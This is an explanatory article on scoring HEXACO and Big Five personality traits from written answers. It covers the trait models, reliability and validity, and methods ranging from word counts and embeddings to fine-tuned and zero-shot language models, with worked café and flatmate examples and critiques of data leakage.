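# Predicting HEXACO and Big Five Personality Traits from Free-Text Answers

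## What does it mean to read a personality trait from someone's writing?

Text-based personality assessment estimates a person's traits from what they have written or said. Psychologists usually measure traits with questionnaires, in which people rate how well a series of statements describes them. In text-based assessment, a program instead takes a person's answer to an open question and returns a score for a trait. Some programs count words, and others pass the whole answer through a language model.

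Suppose the question is how the person last dealt with someone who let them down, and the answer runs:

> My flatmate forgot the rent again. I was cross for about an hour, then we sat down and set up a standing order. There's no point staying angry with someone you live with.

A program might give this invented answer a score of 3.6 for Agreeableness, on a scale from 1 to 5. *Psychometric Properties of the HEXACO-100* (Lee and Ashton, 2016) reports that average scores on the questionnaire most HEXACO research uses are mostly close to the midpoint of 3.0, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 0.6. A score of 3.6 would therefore be one standard deviation above the average for a typical group, higher than the scores of roughly five people in six.

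A personality trait is a stable tendency to think, feel or behave in a certain way, and people differ in it. The answer about the rent describes a single evening. Reading Agreeableness from it means inferring that the writer would also react more mildly than most people to a rude colleague next month. That inference can be wrong even if the answer is true, because the writer may be patient only with friends, or may have picked the one story out of ten that ended well.

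### The six HEXACO traits

HEXACO is a model of personality named after the initials of its six broad traits (the X is for eXtraversion). The psychologists Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton developed it in the early 2000s. The descriptions below condense the ones they give in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*.

| Trait | People with very high scores | People with very low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | avoid manipulating others, feel little pull toward luxury or status | flatter to get their way, bend rules for profit, feel important |
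| Emotionality | fear physical danger, worry, lean on others, feel empathy | stay calm under threat, keep their concerns to themselves, feel detached |
| Extraversion | like themselves, enjoy company, lead groups with confidence | feel unpopular and awkward at the centre of attention |
| Agreeableness | forgive, judge leniently, compromise, keep their temper | hold grudges, criticise, dig in, anger quickly |
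| Conscientiousness | keep order, work hard, check for mistakes, deliberate | avoid hard tasks, tolerate errors, act on impulse |
| Openness to Experience | lose themselves in art and nature, ask questions, welcome odd ideas | find most art unimpressive, avoid creative pursuits |

Psychologists divide each trait into four narrower ones called facets. The facets of Openness are Aesthetic Appreciation (enjoying beauty in art and nature), Inquisitiveness (wanting to know about the natural and human world), Creativity (liking new solutions and original thought) and Unconventionality (being receptive to strange or radical ideas). The facets of Agreeableness are Forgivingness (trusting people again after they have done harm), Gentleness (being reluctant to judge others harshly), Flexibility (being willing to give way, even to unreasonable suggestions) and Patience (being slow to anger).

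The flatmate story gives evidence about Forgivingness and Patience, and perhaps a little about Flexibility. It contains almost nothing about Gentleness, so a score for the whole trait is partly a guess.

Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness sound alike but concern different situations. Lee and Ashton describe Honesty-Humility as the tendency to treat people fairly when one could get away with exploiting them, and Agreeableness as the tendency to stay patient with people who may be treating one unfairly.

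### Two traits called Agreeableness

Much of the research on scoring text uses the Big Five, the most widely used model of personality. Its traits are Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Neuroticism and Openness to Experience. HEXACO adds Honesty-Humility and has Emotionality in place of Neuroticism. Extraversion, Conscientiousness and Openness are about the same in both models, but Agreeableness differs despite the shared name.

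HEXACO Agreeableness blends Big Five Agreeableness with low Neuroticism, as Denissen, Soto and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incorporating prosocial vs. antisocial trait content in Big Five measurement*. In the Big Five Inventory-2, a popular 60-item questionnaire, Agreeableness consists of compassion, respectfulness and trust. HEXACO Agreeableness leaves out compassion. HEXACO places much of that warmth in Emotionality, which includes empathy and attachment, and in a separate Altruism scale that spans three of the six traits. Some Big Five questionnaires put anger under Neuroticism, but in HEXACO it belongs to the low end of Agreeableness.

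A nurse who grieves with patients' families but loses their temper with colleagues twice a week can still get a respectable Big Five Agreeableness score, because some of its items measure compassion. Their HEXACO Agreeableness score will be low because that scale mostly measures grudges and temper.

Two studies show the same thing in data. *The HEXACO Personality Space Before and After Re-Rotation* (2024) rebuilt the Big Five from HEXACO scores, and its closest approximations of Big Five Agreeableness were mixtures of HEXACO Agreeableness, Emotionality and Honesty-Humility. In *Study Report*, written for the website Clearer Thinking, Over gave 343 Americans a questionnaire for each model. Four of the Big Five traits matched their HEXACO counterparts closely, while Agreeableness spread across the same three HEXACO traits. The two questionnaires had 55 of their 102 questions in common, which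 must account for some of the close matches and makes the spread of Agreeableness more notable.

Researchers cannot simply average a result for "Agreeableness" from a Big Five study with one from a HEXACO study. A program trained on Big Five scores learns to detect sympathy in a text, but sympathy is a poor predictor of how quickly the writer loses patience, which is central to Agreeableness in HEXACO. Results for Openness are easier to compare across the two models.

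Researchers still disagree about whether a sixth personality trait is needed. Lee and Ashton argue that HEXACO questionnaires capture essentially everything valid in Big Five questionnaires, but not vice versa. Denissen and colleagues tried to add a separate honesty scale to the Big Five Inventory-2 but could not keep it distinct from Agreeableness. They concluded that, within that questionnaire, honesty works best as a part of Agreeableness. In Over's data, the sixth factor explained less than half as much of the variation in answers as the fifth. Texts can be scored without settling this dispute, but it matters which version of Agreeableness a program has learned to predict.

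### The lexical hypothesis, and what it leaves open

The Big Five and HEXACO models both rest on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that speakers of a language coin words for the differences between people that matter to them. If that is right, a dictionary contains a rough inventory of personality. Saucier and Goldberg (2001) describe in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* how researchers applied this idea to English. The psychologist Warren Norman's team extracted 18,125 terms for describing people from an unabridged dictionary. They discarded purely evaluative, medical and physical terms and set aside words for temporary states and social roles, which left about 2,800 words for stable traits. Goldberg cut these to 1,710, and later to 540.

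Students then rated themselves and other people on the words. Researchers analyzed the ratings with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that rise and fall together. People rated high on "talkative" also tend to be rated high on "energetic" and low on "reserved", so those words fall into one group, which a researcher names. In English and German, the words formed five large groups. Later studies in a wider range of languages often found six, which became the basis for HEXACO.

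The fact that a language has words for personality traits does not imply that a person's writing reveals their traits. Both models are based on ratings of people on words that the researchers supplied, not on analyses of anything those people wrote. The existence of the word "quarrelsome" shows that English speakers care about who starts arguments, but it is no reason to expect quarrelsome people to write the word, or to write differently from anyone else. Saucier and Goldberg caution that trait words describe how people appear but do not necessarily explain why, and that the lexical approach does not assume that the attributes are stable.

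Whether word use reveals traits is a separate, empirical question, and researchers answer it with correlations. A correlation (r) is a number from -1 to 1 that says how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. To compute it, one converts each score to its distance from the average in standard deviations (z), multiplies each person's two values, and averages the products over all n people:

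$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{x,i}\, z_{y,i}$$

If people who are above average on one measure are usually above average on the other, the products are mostly positive and r is high. If the two measures are unrelated, the products cancel and r is near 0. Squaring r gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences between people on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other can account for. For example, an r of 0.30 explains only 9% of the variance.

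In *Don't Pull Any Old Personality Taxonomy From the Shelf*, Karl and Fischer (2026) had 317 students write roughly a page about who they are as a person and fill in the Big Five Inventory-2. In their first analysis, they counted how often each student used trait words from a list of 405 drawn from Goldberg's 1,710. Use of words for the high end of a trait correlated with self-ratings of that trait at 0.12 on average, which explains about 1.5% of the variance. The strongest correlation was -0.31, between use of words for low Extraversion and self-rated Extraversion. For Openness, the correlations were close to zero (0.06 for words at the high end and 0.02 for words at the low end).

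A second list, made up of words the students themselves had proposed for each trait, did somewhat better. Its words for the high end of each trait averaged 0.19. Those for high Openness reached 0.24, but this fell to 0.16 once Karl and Fischer removed words that had appeared in their instructions to the students.

These results are weak even though the conditions should have been favourable, since the task was self-description and the listed words name the traits outright. But counting listed words is about the crudest method there is. In the flatmate story, it would find at most "angry" and "cross", and both would push the estimate in the wrong direction.

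### Self-ratings and observer ratings

Karl and Fischer compared their word counts with self-ratings, as most studies of text-based scores do. A self-rating is a trait score from a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves. The 100-item HEXACO questionnaire has 16 statements for each trait, and people respond to each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some statements describe the low end of the trait, so they are scored in reverse. The trait score is the average across the 16 statements. An observer rating comes from someone else, such as a friend who answers the same statements about the person or a stranger who has read only the person's written answers.

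Neither a self-rating nor a friend's rating is the true trait. People know their own thoughts and how they behave when alone, but they have a stake in the result, and they judge their own patience against their own idea of what is normal. Friends have less at stake but see only part of a person's life. Lee and Ashton suspect that ratings of Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness also depend on the current state of the relationship, so that someone who has just quarrelled with a friend rates the friend lower on both. In their data, the two traits correlated more strongly in observer ratings (0.39) than in self-ratings (0.30), as this explanation would predict, but they could not test it directly.

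Average self-ratings show little sign that people flatter themselves. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis covering 33,033 people, found that average Big Five self-ratings generally did not differ from average ratings by people who knew the participants. Lee and Ashton's students rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation higher on Openness than their friends rated them, but lower on Agreeableness. However, the averages can match even when the two sets of ratings disagree a good deal about individuals. If half the group flatter themselves and the other half are too modest, the errors can cancel out in the average but still change how people rank.

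Researchers have no true personality score to check against, so they look at whether imperfect measures agree. Connelly and Ones (2010) pooled ratings of 44,178 people and judged observers' accuracy by whether they agreed with one another, whether they agreed with the person they rated, and whether their ratings predicted behaviour.

The best single benchmark for HEXACO comes from Lee and Ashton, who had 2,863 self-ratings, each paired with a rating by a close acquaintance. The acquaintances were friends, partners and relatives who had known the person they rated for five years on average.

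| Trait | Correlation between self-rating and acquaintance's rating | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionality | 0.61 | 37% |
| Extraversion | 0.56 | 31% |
| Openness to Experience | 0.56 | 31% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.52 | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 0.47 | 22% |
| Honesty-Humility | 0.46 | 21% |

This is high agreement by the standards of personality research. *Meta-Analytic Investigations of the HEXACO Personality Inventory(-Revised)* (Moshagen, Thielmann and colleagues, 2019) also reports high agreement across a much larger body of studies. A program whose Agreeableness scores correlated at 0.47 with self-ratings would match them about as well as a close friend's ratings do.

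The comparison slightly favors the program, though. Its developers may have trained it to reproduce self-ratings, and friends have no such training. The answer and the questionnaire also come from the same person, so someone who likes to appear easygoing can do so in both. The two will then agree for a reason that has little to do with how easygoing the person is.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives consistent results, either when it is repeated or between its two halves. In *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) gave the questionnaire to 416 people twice, about 13 days apart. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.86 for Agreeableness and 0.88 for Openness. For single statements, the median correlation was only 0.65, because a whim or a misreading can change the answer to one statement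 but tends to average out over 16. A score from one short answer is likely to be unreliable for the same reason. Earlier work cited by Henry and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 for Agreeableness after two years, which supports the view that it is a stable tendency, though some people had evidently changed or answered differently.

Many studies instead report internal consistency, usually as a coefficient called alpha, because it can be measured in one sitting. Alpha rises when the statements in a scale get similar answers, so it is a doubtful substitute when a trait is broad. In Henry and colleagues' sample, the Unconventionality facet of Openness had an alpha of only 0.54, yet people's scores on it correlated at 0.78 across the 13 days. Facets with higher retest correlations also tended to show closer agreement between self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings, but facets with higher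 alphas did not.

A measure can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. A bathroom scale, for example, gives nearly the same reading every morning but doesn't measure Openness. Validity is whether a score measures what it is named for, and there are several kinds.

Convergent validity is agreement between two different measures of the same trait, such as the correlation of 0.56 between people's own Openness ratings and their acquaintances' ratings of them.

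Discriminant validity is the degree to which scores for different traits stay distinct. In the same data, self-ratings on one trait never correlated above 0.20 with an acquaintance's rating on another, so the acquaintances were judging particular traits and not just how much they liked the person. "Grit", which its proponents present as a separate trait, is not clearly distinct from Conscientiousness. A meta-analysis by Credé, Tynan and Harms, cited in McGrath (2017), estimated the correlation between them at 0.84 after correction for unreliability, which makes them nearly the same trait. Text-based scores can have the same problem. If a program measures only how cheerful an answer sounds, its scores may correlate fairly well with self-rated Agreeableness and equally well with self-rated Extraversion.

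Criterion validity is how well a score predicts something outside the test. For example, Denissen and colleagues note that Honesty-Humility scores predict how much people give away in the dictator game, where a player divides money with another person who cannot object or retaliate. Such links are often modest. When Over used all six HEXACO scores together to predict 66 facts about people's lives, from employment to hours of sleep, the average accuracy was about 0.20 on a scale comparable to r.

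### Correcting for unreliability

Unreliable measures make correlations smaller than they would otherwise be. Classical test theory treats each score as a true value plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from the true values. Errors that are random and unrelated to one another add scatter without adding any agreement. The correlation that a study observes is then the correlation between the true values, multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Dividing by that square root undoes the shrinkage:

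$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y}}$$

If a text-based score correlates at 0.28 with a questionnaire whose reliability is 0.70, correcting for the questionnaire's unreliability alone gives a correlation of about 0.33 (0.28 divided by 0.84, the square root of 0.70). This treats the text-based score as if it had a reliability of 1. If its reliability were also 0.70, correcting for both would give 0.40.

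The corrected correlation estimates how strongly the two things would be related if both were measured without error. This answers a theoretical question, but it doesn't make the score a program gave someone more accurate. The correction also doesn't remove real disagreement. For example, self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings of Agreeableness correlate at 0.47. With a reliability of 0.84 for each, the corrected correlation is 0.56, still far from 1, so most of the disagreement comes from something other than random error.

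The formula can also overcorrect, because it assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. A bad mood on the day of the study, for example, could make both the written answer and the questionnaire responses more negative. The result also depends on which reliability coefficient is used. For the Unconventionality facet, an observed correlation of 0.28 becomes 0.38 with the alpha that Henry and colleagues found and 0.32 with their retest coefficient, so a corrected correlation is hard to interpret unless the study reports which coefficient it used.

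## How does a program turn free-text answers into a trait score?

To score an answer, a program has to turn its words into numbers and then combine the numbers into a trait score. Researchers do this in five main ways, and one short answer can go through all of them. Suppose a job interview includes a question about helping out the team, and an applicant who works in a café writes:

> Our baker was ill on Saturday, so I came in at five and tried a bread recipe I had never made before. It was a mad rush, but I was happy to help and we opened on time.

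The trait to score is Openness. A human reader would probably notice the untried recipe and place the applicant a little above average. This invented answer has only 38 words. *Explainable Personality Prediction Using Answers to Open-Ended Interview Questions* (Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke, 2022) left out real interview answers of fewer than 50 words.

### Counting words in fixed categories

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a program that compares every word of a text with more than 100 ready-made word lists. According to LIWC's *How It Works*, the lists cover such things as emotions, thinking styles and social concerns, and the program calculates the percentage of the text's words that match each list.

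In the café answer, "I" appears three times, so first-person singular words make up 7.9% of the words. "Our" and "we" make up 5.3%, which is the score for first-person plural. "Happy" gives 2.6% for positive emotion, and "mad" gives 2.6% for anger. Anger words also count as negative emotion words, so "mad" also adds 2.6% to negative emotion.

But the café worker was busy, not angry. LIWC's makers use "mad" as an example of this kind of error. They argue that it seldom matters, because a happy writer will usually use several positive words and few other angry ones. This is reasonable for a long text, but in a 38-word answer, the one wrong match accounts for the entire anger score. LIWC's makers advise some scepticism about any text shorter than 25 to 50 words.

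To turn these percentages into a trait score, a researcher needs people who have both written something and filled in a personality questionnaire, and then checks which categories correlate with which trait. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) pooled many such correlations between LIWC categories and the Big Five. A regression can then combine the categories by multiplying each percentage by a weight and adding up the results, using the weights that bring the totals closest to the questionnaire scores.

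The word lists require no training data, but the regression requires several times as many people with known trait scores as it has weights to estimate.

### Weighting words by rarity and adding topics

A fixed list contains only the words its makers thought of. Researchers can instead take the vocabulary from the answers themselves. The usual weighting scheme is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". A word's value rises with the number of times it appears in the answer and falls with the number of other answers that contain it. In the simplest version,

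$$\text{value} = \text{count in this answer} \times \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{number of answers}}{\text{number of answers containing the word}}\right)$$

This toy example uses 1,000 training answers, a three-word vocabulary and invented weights. Each word appears once in the café answer.

| Word | Training answers containing it | TF-IDF value | Weight for Openness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
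| help | 500 | 0.69 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| tried | 100 | 2.30 | +0.10 | +0.23 |
| recipe | 10 | 4.61 | +0.05 | +0.23 |

The regression also has a starting value, say 3.20, which is the score for an answer with none of the three words. The café answer gets 3.20 − 0.07 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 3.59.

The TF-IDF value reflects only how rare "recipe" is and does not measure personality. The weight for Openness comes from the training data, and it is positive if people who use the word tend to rate themselves as more open than people who don't. For "recipe", the weight is based on ten answers, so one or two keen cooks with high self-ratings could have produced it. The words "never" and "before", which show that the recipe was new to the writer, do not affect the score because they are not in the vocabulary.

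Dai and colleagues first removed numbers and very common words and reduced the rest to their dictionary forms, so that "tried" became "try". They then used the 2,000 most common words and short phrases that remained. Removing very common words usually deletes "I" and "we", which LIWC counts.

They also added 100 topics using latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each answer as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. LDA estimates both from the answers, without using trait scores. One topic might contain "bread", "oven", "kitchen" and "shift", and the café answer might be 60% that topic. Someone who wrote "dough" would then get a similar topic score to someone who wrote "bread", even if "dough" was too rare to be included in the vocabulary. With these topics, each answer became a row of 2,100 numbers.

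Estimating weights for thousands of words requires data from many people. *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) used the posts and self-ratings of 66,732 Facebook users to build its model.

LIWC and TF-IDF largely ignore word order, so "I helped the manager" and "the manager helped me" look almost the same. They also ignore context. Kjell, Kjell and Schwartz (2023), in *Beyond rating scales*, point out that "great" means something different in "a great mess", and that the dictionary WordNet lists at least 52 senses of "play".

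### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. GloVe, an early method, derives embeddings for words from how often they occur near one another in a very large body of text. "Bread" and "dough" occur near the same words, so they get similar lists. Dai and colleagues used a version with 300 numbers per word. Averaging the lists for the 38 words in the café answer gives one list of 300 numbers for the whole answer. However, GloVe has only one list for each word, so "mad" gets the same numbers in "mad rush" as in "mad at".

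Transformers, the networks behind current language models, take the surrounding words into account. Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's list by mixing in information from the other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. By the last layer, the list for "mad" in the café answer should be closer to the one for "hectic" than to the one for "furious". The program then pools the token lists into one list for the whole answer, for instance by averaging them.

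A transformer gains this ability during pretraining. Developers of models like these hide words in huge amounts of ordinary text and adjust the network until it predicts the missing words well. Pretraining involves no trait scores, so a separate model has to link the embedding to Openness.

One option is ridge regression, which Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, applied to interviews with 518 people. Their longest embeddings had 3,072 numbers, and they had 414 people to train on. With more weights than people, an ordinary regression could reproduce every training score exactly and still be useless for anyone new. Ridge regression prevents this by penalizing large weights. It picks the weights w that minimize

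$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \alpha \sum_j w_j^2$$

where y is a person's self-rating, ŷ is the prediction, and α sets the strength of the penalty. To score the café answer, the program does the same arithmetic as in the toy example, but with 3,072 products instead of three. The weights no longer belong to words, so nobody can look down the list and see why the score came out as it did.

Dai and colleagues used a random forest of 100 decision trees instead. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to an answer's numbers, such as whether the 41st is above 0.2, to place the answer in a small group of similar training answers. The tree predicts the average self-rating in that group, and the forest averages the predictions of all the trees. If three trees put the café answer in groups that average 3.4, 3.7 and 3.5, the average of their predictions is 3.53. Unlike ridge regression, a forest can use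 a number that helps predict the trait only when some other number is high.

Embeddings need fewer scored people than word weights do, because pretraining has already grouped words by meaning. According to Kjell and colleagues, researchers who first compressed the embeddings into fewer numbers have trained models on as few as 50 people, and with about 500 people they came close to the accuracy of large-scale models. Zhu and colleagues tried training sets of 82 to 414 people and found no consistent gain from the larger ones, which they suspect is partly because they never tuned the penalty. Embeddings are also cheap to compute. Maharjan and colleagues paid about $20 for a commercial model to embed 935,102 Reddit posts. It took 48 hours, while free models took about two hours.

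### Fine-tuning a transformer

Ridge regression and random forests use the embeddings unchanged, while fine-tuning alters them by training the language model further on texts paired with trait scores.

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, puts a special marker at the start of every text. Attention mixes information from the whole answer into this marker, so its final list of 768 numbers can serve as a summary vector. For fine-tuning, researchers add a regression layer, which multiplies each of the 768 numbers (h) by a weight and adds a constant:

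$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{768} w_j h_j$$

They then choose a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Dai and colleagues used the mean squared error over all n training answers:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose the café worker's self-rating for Openness is 3.9 and the model's current output is 3.4. The error is 0.5, so its square adds 0.25 to the sum. The training software calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then moves every weight in the transformer and the regression layer slightly in the direction that lowers it. After thousands of these adjustments, the summary vector contains more of the information that distinguishes the answers of people who rate themselves as open. A model for Extraversion is trained separately and produces a different summary of the same answer.

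Dai and colleagues first continued BERT's pretraining on about three million interview answers, and called the result InterviewBERT. This step needed no trait scores. They then fine-tuned the model using self-ratings from 8,317 to 23,293 applicants, depending on the trait.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper variant. It freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA replaces it with

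$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where s is a fixed scaling factor, B is a tall, thin table and A is a short, wide one. Their shared dimension is the rank. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. A typical attention table in that model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, the smallest that Zhu and colleagues tried, A and B have 65,536 weights between them, which is 0.4% as many. This saves memory and computing time, but the scored people still have to come from somewhere, and Zhu and colleagues call their own sample modest for a model of that size.

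They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial chat model, on transcripts paired with the correct scores for all five traits. The model learns to write the five scores as text, without a regression layer.

### Zero-shot scoring

Zero-shot scoring means asking a general language model to rate a trait without training it on any scored examples. The researcher writes a prompt, usually with the following parts, shown here in invented but typical wording.

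| Part of the prompt | Wording for the café answer |
|---|---|
| Role | You are a psychologist who specializes in personality assessment. |
| Trait definition | Openness to Experience means enjoying beauty, being curious, liking new solutions and welcoming unusual ideas. |
| Scale | Rate the writer from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), to one decimal place. |
| Answers | The interview question, followed by the applicant's 38 words. |
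| Output format | Give only the trait name and the score, with no explanation. |

The model might return 3.8. It generates this number like any other text, by predicting a likely continuation of the prompt. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two common extensions. Few-shot prompting adds worked examples, and chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason through intermediate steps before it answers.

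The trait definition in a prompt needs more care than it often gets. Maharjan and colleagues' prompt defined Openness as "fantasy, aesthetics, values" and didn't mention curiosity or trying new things. A model that kept strictly to this definition would find little Openness in an answer about trying a new bread recipe. The prompt put angry hostility under Neuroticism, which suits the Big Five but would have to change in a prompt for HEXACO. It also described the text as a person's responses to five questions, although the text was a Reddit post.

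Other researchers have varied nearly every part of this method. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, described both ends of each trait with adjectives from a questionnaire and asked for a rating from 1 to 7. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* used a scale from −0.5 to +0.5, and some versions of its prompt also asked how confident the model was. Zhu (2025) had models predict a person's response to each questionnaire statement as well as the trait scores. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) scored symptoms of mental illness instead of ordinary traits and told the model to respond as if it were the participant.

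Researchers often average several scores for the same text. Marengo and colleagues ran each prompt ten times because a chat model's output can vary between runs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave nearly the same ratings every time, while GPT-4o varied more and so benefited more from averaging. Averaging reduces this random variation, but it would not correct a consistent bias, such as a tendency to overrate cheerful writers.

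Averaging across different models can reduce errors of that sort, provided the models don't all share them. If each of k models has the same error variance σ², and the errors of any two models correlate at ρ, the error variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging the scores from six models removes 83% of the error variance if the models' errors are unrelated. If the errors correlate at 0.5, averaging removes only 42%, and adding more models can't raise that above 50%. Some overlap in errors is likely because language models learn from much the same text. Averaging still seems worthwhile, since Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, found that the average of seven models agreed with self-ratings better than the individual models did.

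Zero-shot scoring needs people whose trait scores are already known only to check whether it works. Adding a trait means writing another definition, whereas fine-tuning typically takes a large sample and a new model for each thing measured, as Ringwald and colleagues point out. The comparison of current models with self-ratings addresses whether zero-shot scoring is less accurate than fine-tuning.

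### Choosing what the model should predict

Except in zero-shot scoring, researchers have to pick a target, the known score the model learns to reproduce. Most use self-ratings, and some use ratings by observers. *Analysis and Modeling of Self-Reported and Observer-Reported Personality Scores* says it is unclear which is better, at least for recognizing personality from speech.

The choice determines what the score means. A model trained on self-ratings estimates how the café worker would fill in a questionnaire. If it is trained on ratings by strangers who have read only the answers, it instead estimates what a reader would conclude from them, which is much easier because everything the readers used is in the text. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained models on direct ratings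 of people's written narratives and got large correlations with those ratings. Such a model can do the work of human raters, but it also learns any mistakes that readers tend to make.

The self-ratings used as the target also depend on the situation in which people gave them. The job applicants in Dai and colleagues' data rated themselves at 4.31 out of 5 for Conscientiousness on average, whereas most HEXACO averages are close to 3. A model trained on these applicants will predict about 4.3 for an average applicant, so its scores shouldn't be compared with norms from people who weren't applying for a job.

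### Scoring answers one at a time or together

An applicant usually answers several questions but has only one self-rating per trait. Dai and colleagues, whose interviews had five to seven questions, tried two ways of handling this. One was to train a model on single answers, each labelled with the applicant's self-rating, and average its predictions for each applicant. The other was to average the embeddings of all an applicant's answers and make one prediction from that average. Scoring each answer separately was more accurate.

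The single-answer labels are crude. If the café worker's self-rating for Openness is 3.9, all their answers get the label 3.9, including one about a missed deadline that has nothing to do with Openness. But the model gets five to seven times as many training examples, and its errors on individual answers partly cancel out when its predictions are averaged.

For a linear model with fixed weights, such as a trained ridge regression, averaging the answers' embeddings and then predicting gives the same score as predicting from each answer and then averaging. The order can still matter during training, and it matters for a random forest, where averaging the embeddings first may hide the one answer that would have triggered a particular split. Zhu and colleagues had to cut long transcripts into chunks of 512 tokens for one of their models, and they suspect that averaging the chunks removed some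 useful detail.

### Testing on people who were not in the training data

A flexible model can do very well on its training data by memorizing it, so researchers test it on data they held back. Dai and colleagues trained on 80% of their data, used 10% to choose settings such as the learning rate, and tested on the remaining 10%.

The data should be split into training and test sets by person, not by text. If five of the café worker's six answers are in the training set, all labelled 3.9, and the sixth is in the test set, the model can learn that answers mentioning bread and a five o'clock start go with 3.9, and then predict the sixth answer's score almost perfectly. This problem is called leakage. The model has recognized the writer without learning anything about Openness, so its predictions will fail for the next baker.

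Maharjan and colleagues' study seems vulnerable to this problem. They used 935,102 posts from at most 1,568 Reddit users, or about 600 posts per user, and treated each post as an independent sample. They describe an 80:10:10 split but do not mention keeping each user's posts together. If they split the posts at random, nearly every user in the test set was also in the training set. This would also make their comparison with zero-shot scoring unfair, because the zero-shot model had no labelled posts from these users.

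Dai and colleagues also do not say whether they split their data by applicant. The applicants in their test set seem to have contributed text to InterviewBERT's extra pretraining as well. This overlap is a milder problem, because the pretraining text did not include anyone's trait scores.

Leakage can also happen through the researcher's choices. Zhu and colleagues had no separate validation set. They tried LoRA at three ranks, tested each on the same test set of about 100 people, and highlighted the best result for each trait. With so few people, the best of three results will be partly luck.

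### Why predicted scores bunch around the average

Models trained on squared error give fewer high and low scores than questionnaires do. Suppose four applicants wrote almost the same answer about bread, and rated their own Openness at 2.8, 3.4, 3.8 and 4.4. Their texts are alike, so the model has to give all four about the same score. If it gives their average, 3.6, the mean squared error is 0.34. If it gives 4.4, the error is 0.98. The average is always the best choice, because for any prediction c,

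$$\text{mean of } (y-c)^2 = \text{variance of } y + (\bar{y}-c)^2$$

and the last term is zero only when c equals the average, ȳ.

The model therefore learns to predict the average self-rating of people who write in a certain way, and the applicants at 2.8 and 4.4 both get 3.6. If the answers contained no information about Openness, the best strategy would be to give everyone the same score. In general, for the best straight-line prediction,

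$$\text{SD of predictions} = r \times \text{SD of self-ratings}$$

where SD is the standard deviation and r is the correlation between predictions and self-ratings. If r is 0.40 and self-ratings have a standard deviation of 0.50, the predictions have one of 0.20. An applicant whose text-based score is two standard deviations above the average is then only 0.4 points above it, whereas on the questionnaire the same rank would mean a full point. A ridge penalty narrows the spread further, and so does averaging the predictions for several answers.

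Dai and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Self-rated Openness had a standard deviation of 0.49 among their applicants. They do not report the standard deviation of predicted scores, but one can estimate it from the difference they report between men and women. The result is about 0.13 or 0.24, depending on which of their two test statistics one uses. The two should agree, so the estimate is rough, but both values are about half the self-rated figure or less.

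The narrowing does not affect correlations, but it matters when someone compares a text-based score with questionnaire norms or uses a fixed cutoff, such as 4.0, that hardly any prediction will reach.

Stretching the predictions to match the spread of the self-ratings makes them less accurate. With self-ratings in standard deviation units, the mean squared error is 1 − r² for the original predictions and 2 − 2r for the stretched ones. At r = 0.40, these errors are 0.84 and 1.20, so the stretched predictions are less accurate than giving everyone the average score, which has an error of 1.00.

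Zero-shot scores are not pulled toward the average in this way, because the model has not been trained to minimize squared error against self-ratings. For the same reason, their average and spread need not match the questionnaire's. Both models that Marengo and colleagues tested rated people well below their self-ratings on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, and generally above them on Extraversion. To correct such offsets, a researcher needs a sample of people with known self-ratings, and if the correction is fitted by minimizing squared error, the scores bunch around the average again.

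## How well are the HEXACO traits predicted, and is Openness easier than Agreeableness?

Dai and colleagues appear to have run the largest study that predicts all six HEXACO traits from free-text answers. Openness was the easiest trait to predict in their data, with a correlation of 0.45 between text-based scores and self-ratings. Agreeableness was the hardest, at 0.28. The study is from 2022 and its language model is now old, but later HEXACO studies are much smaller or omit some traits.

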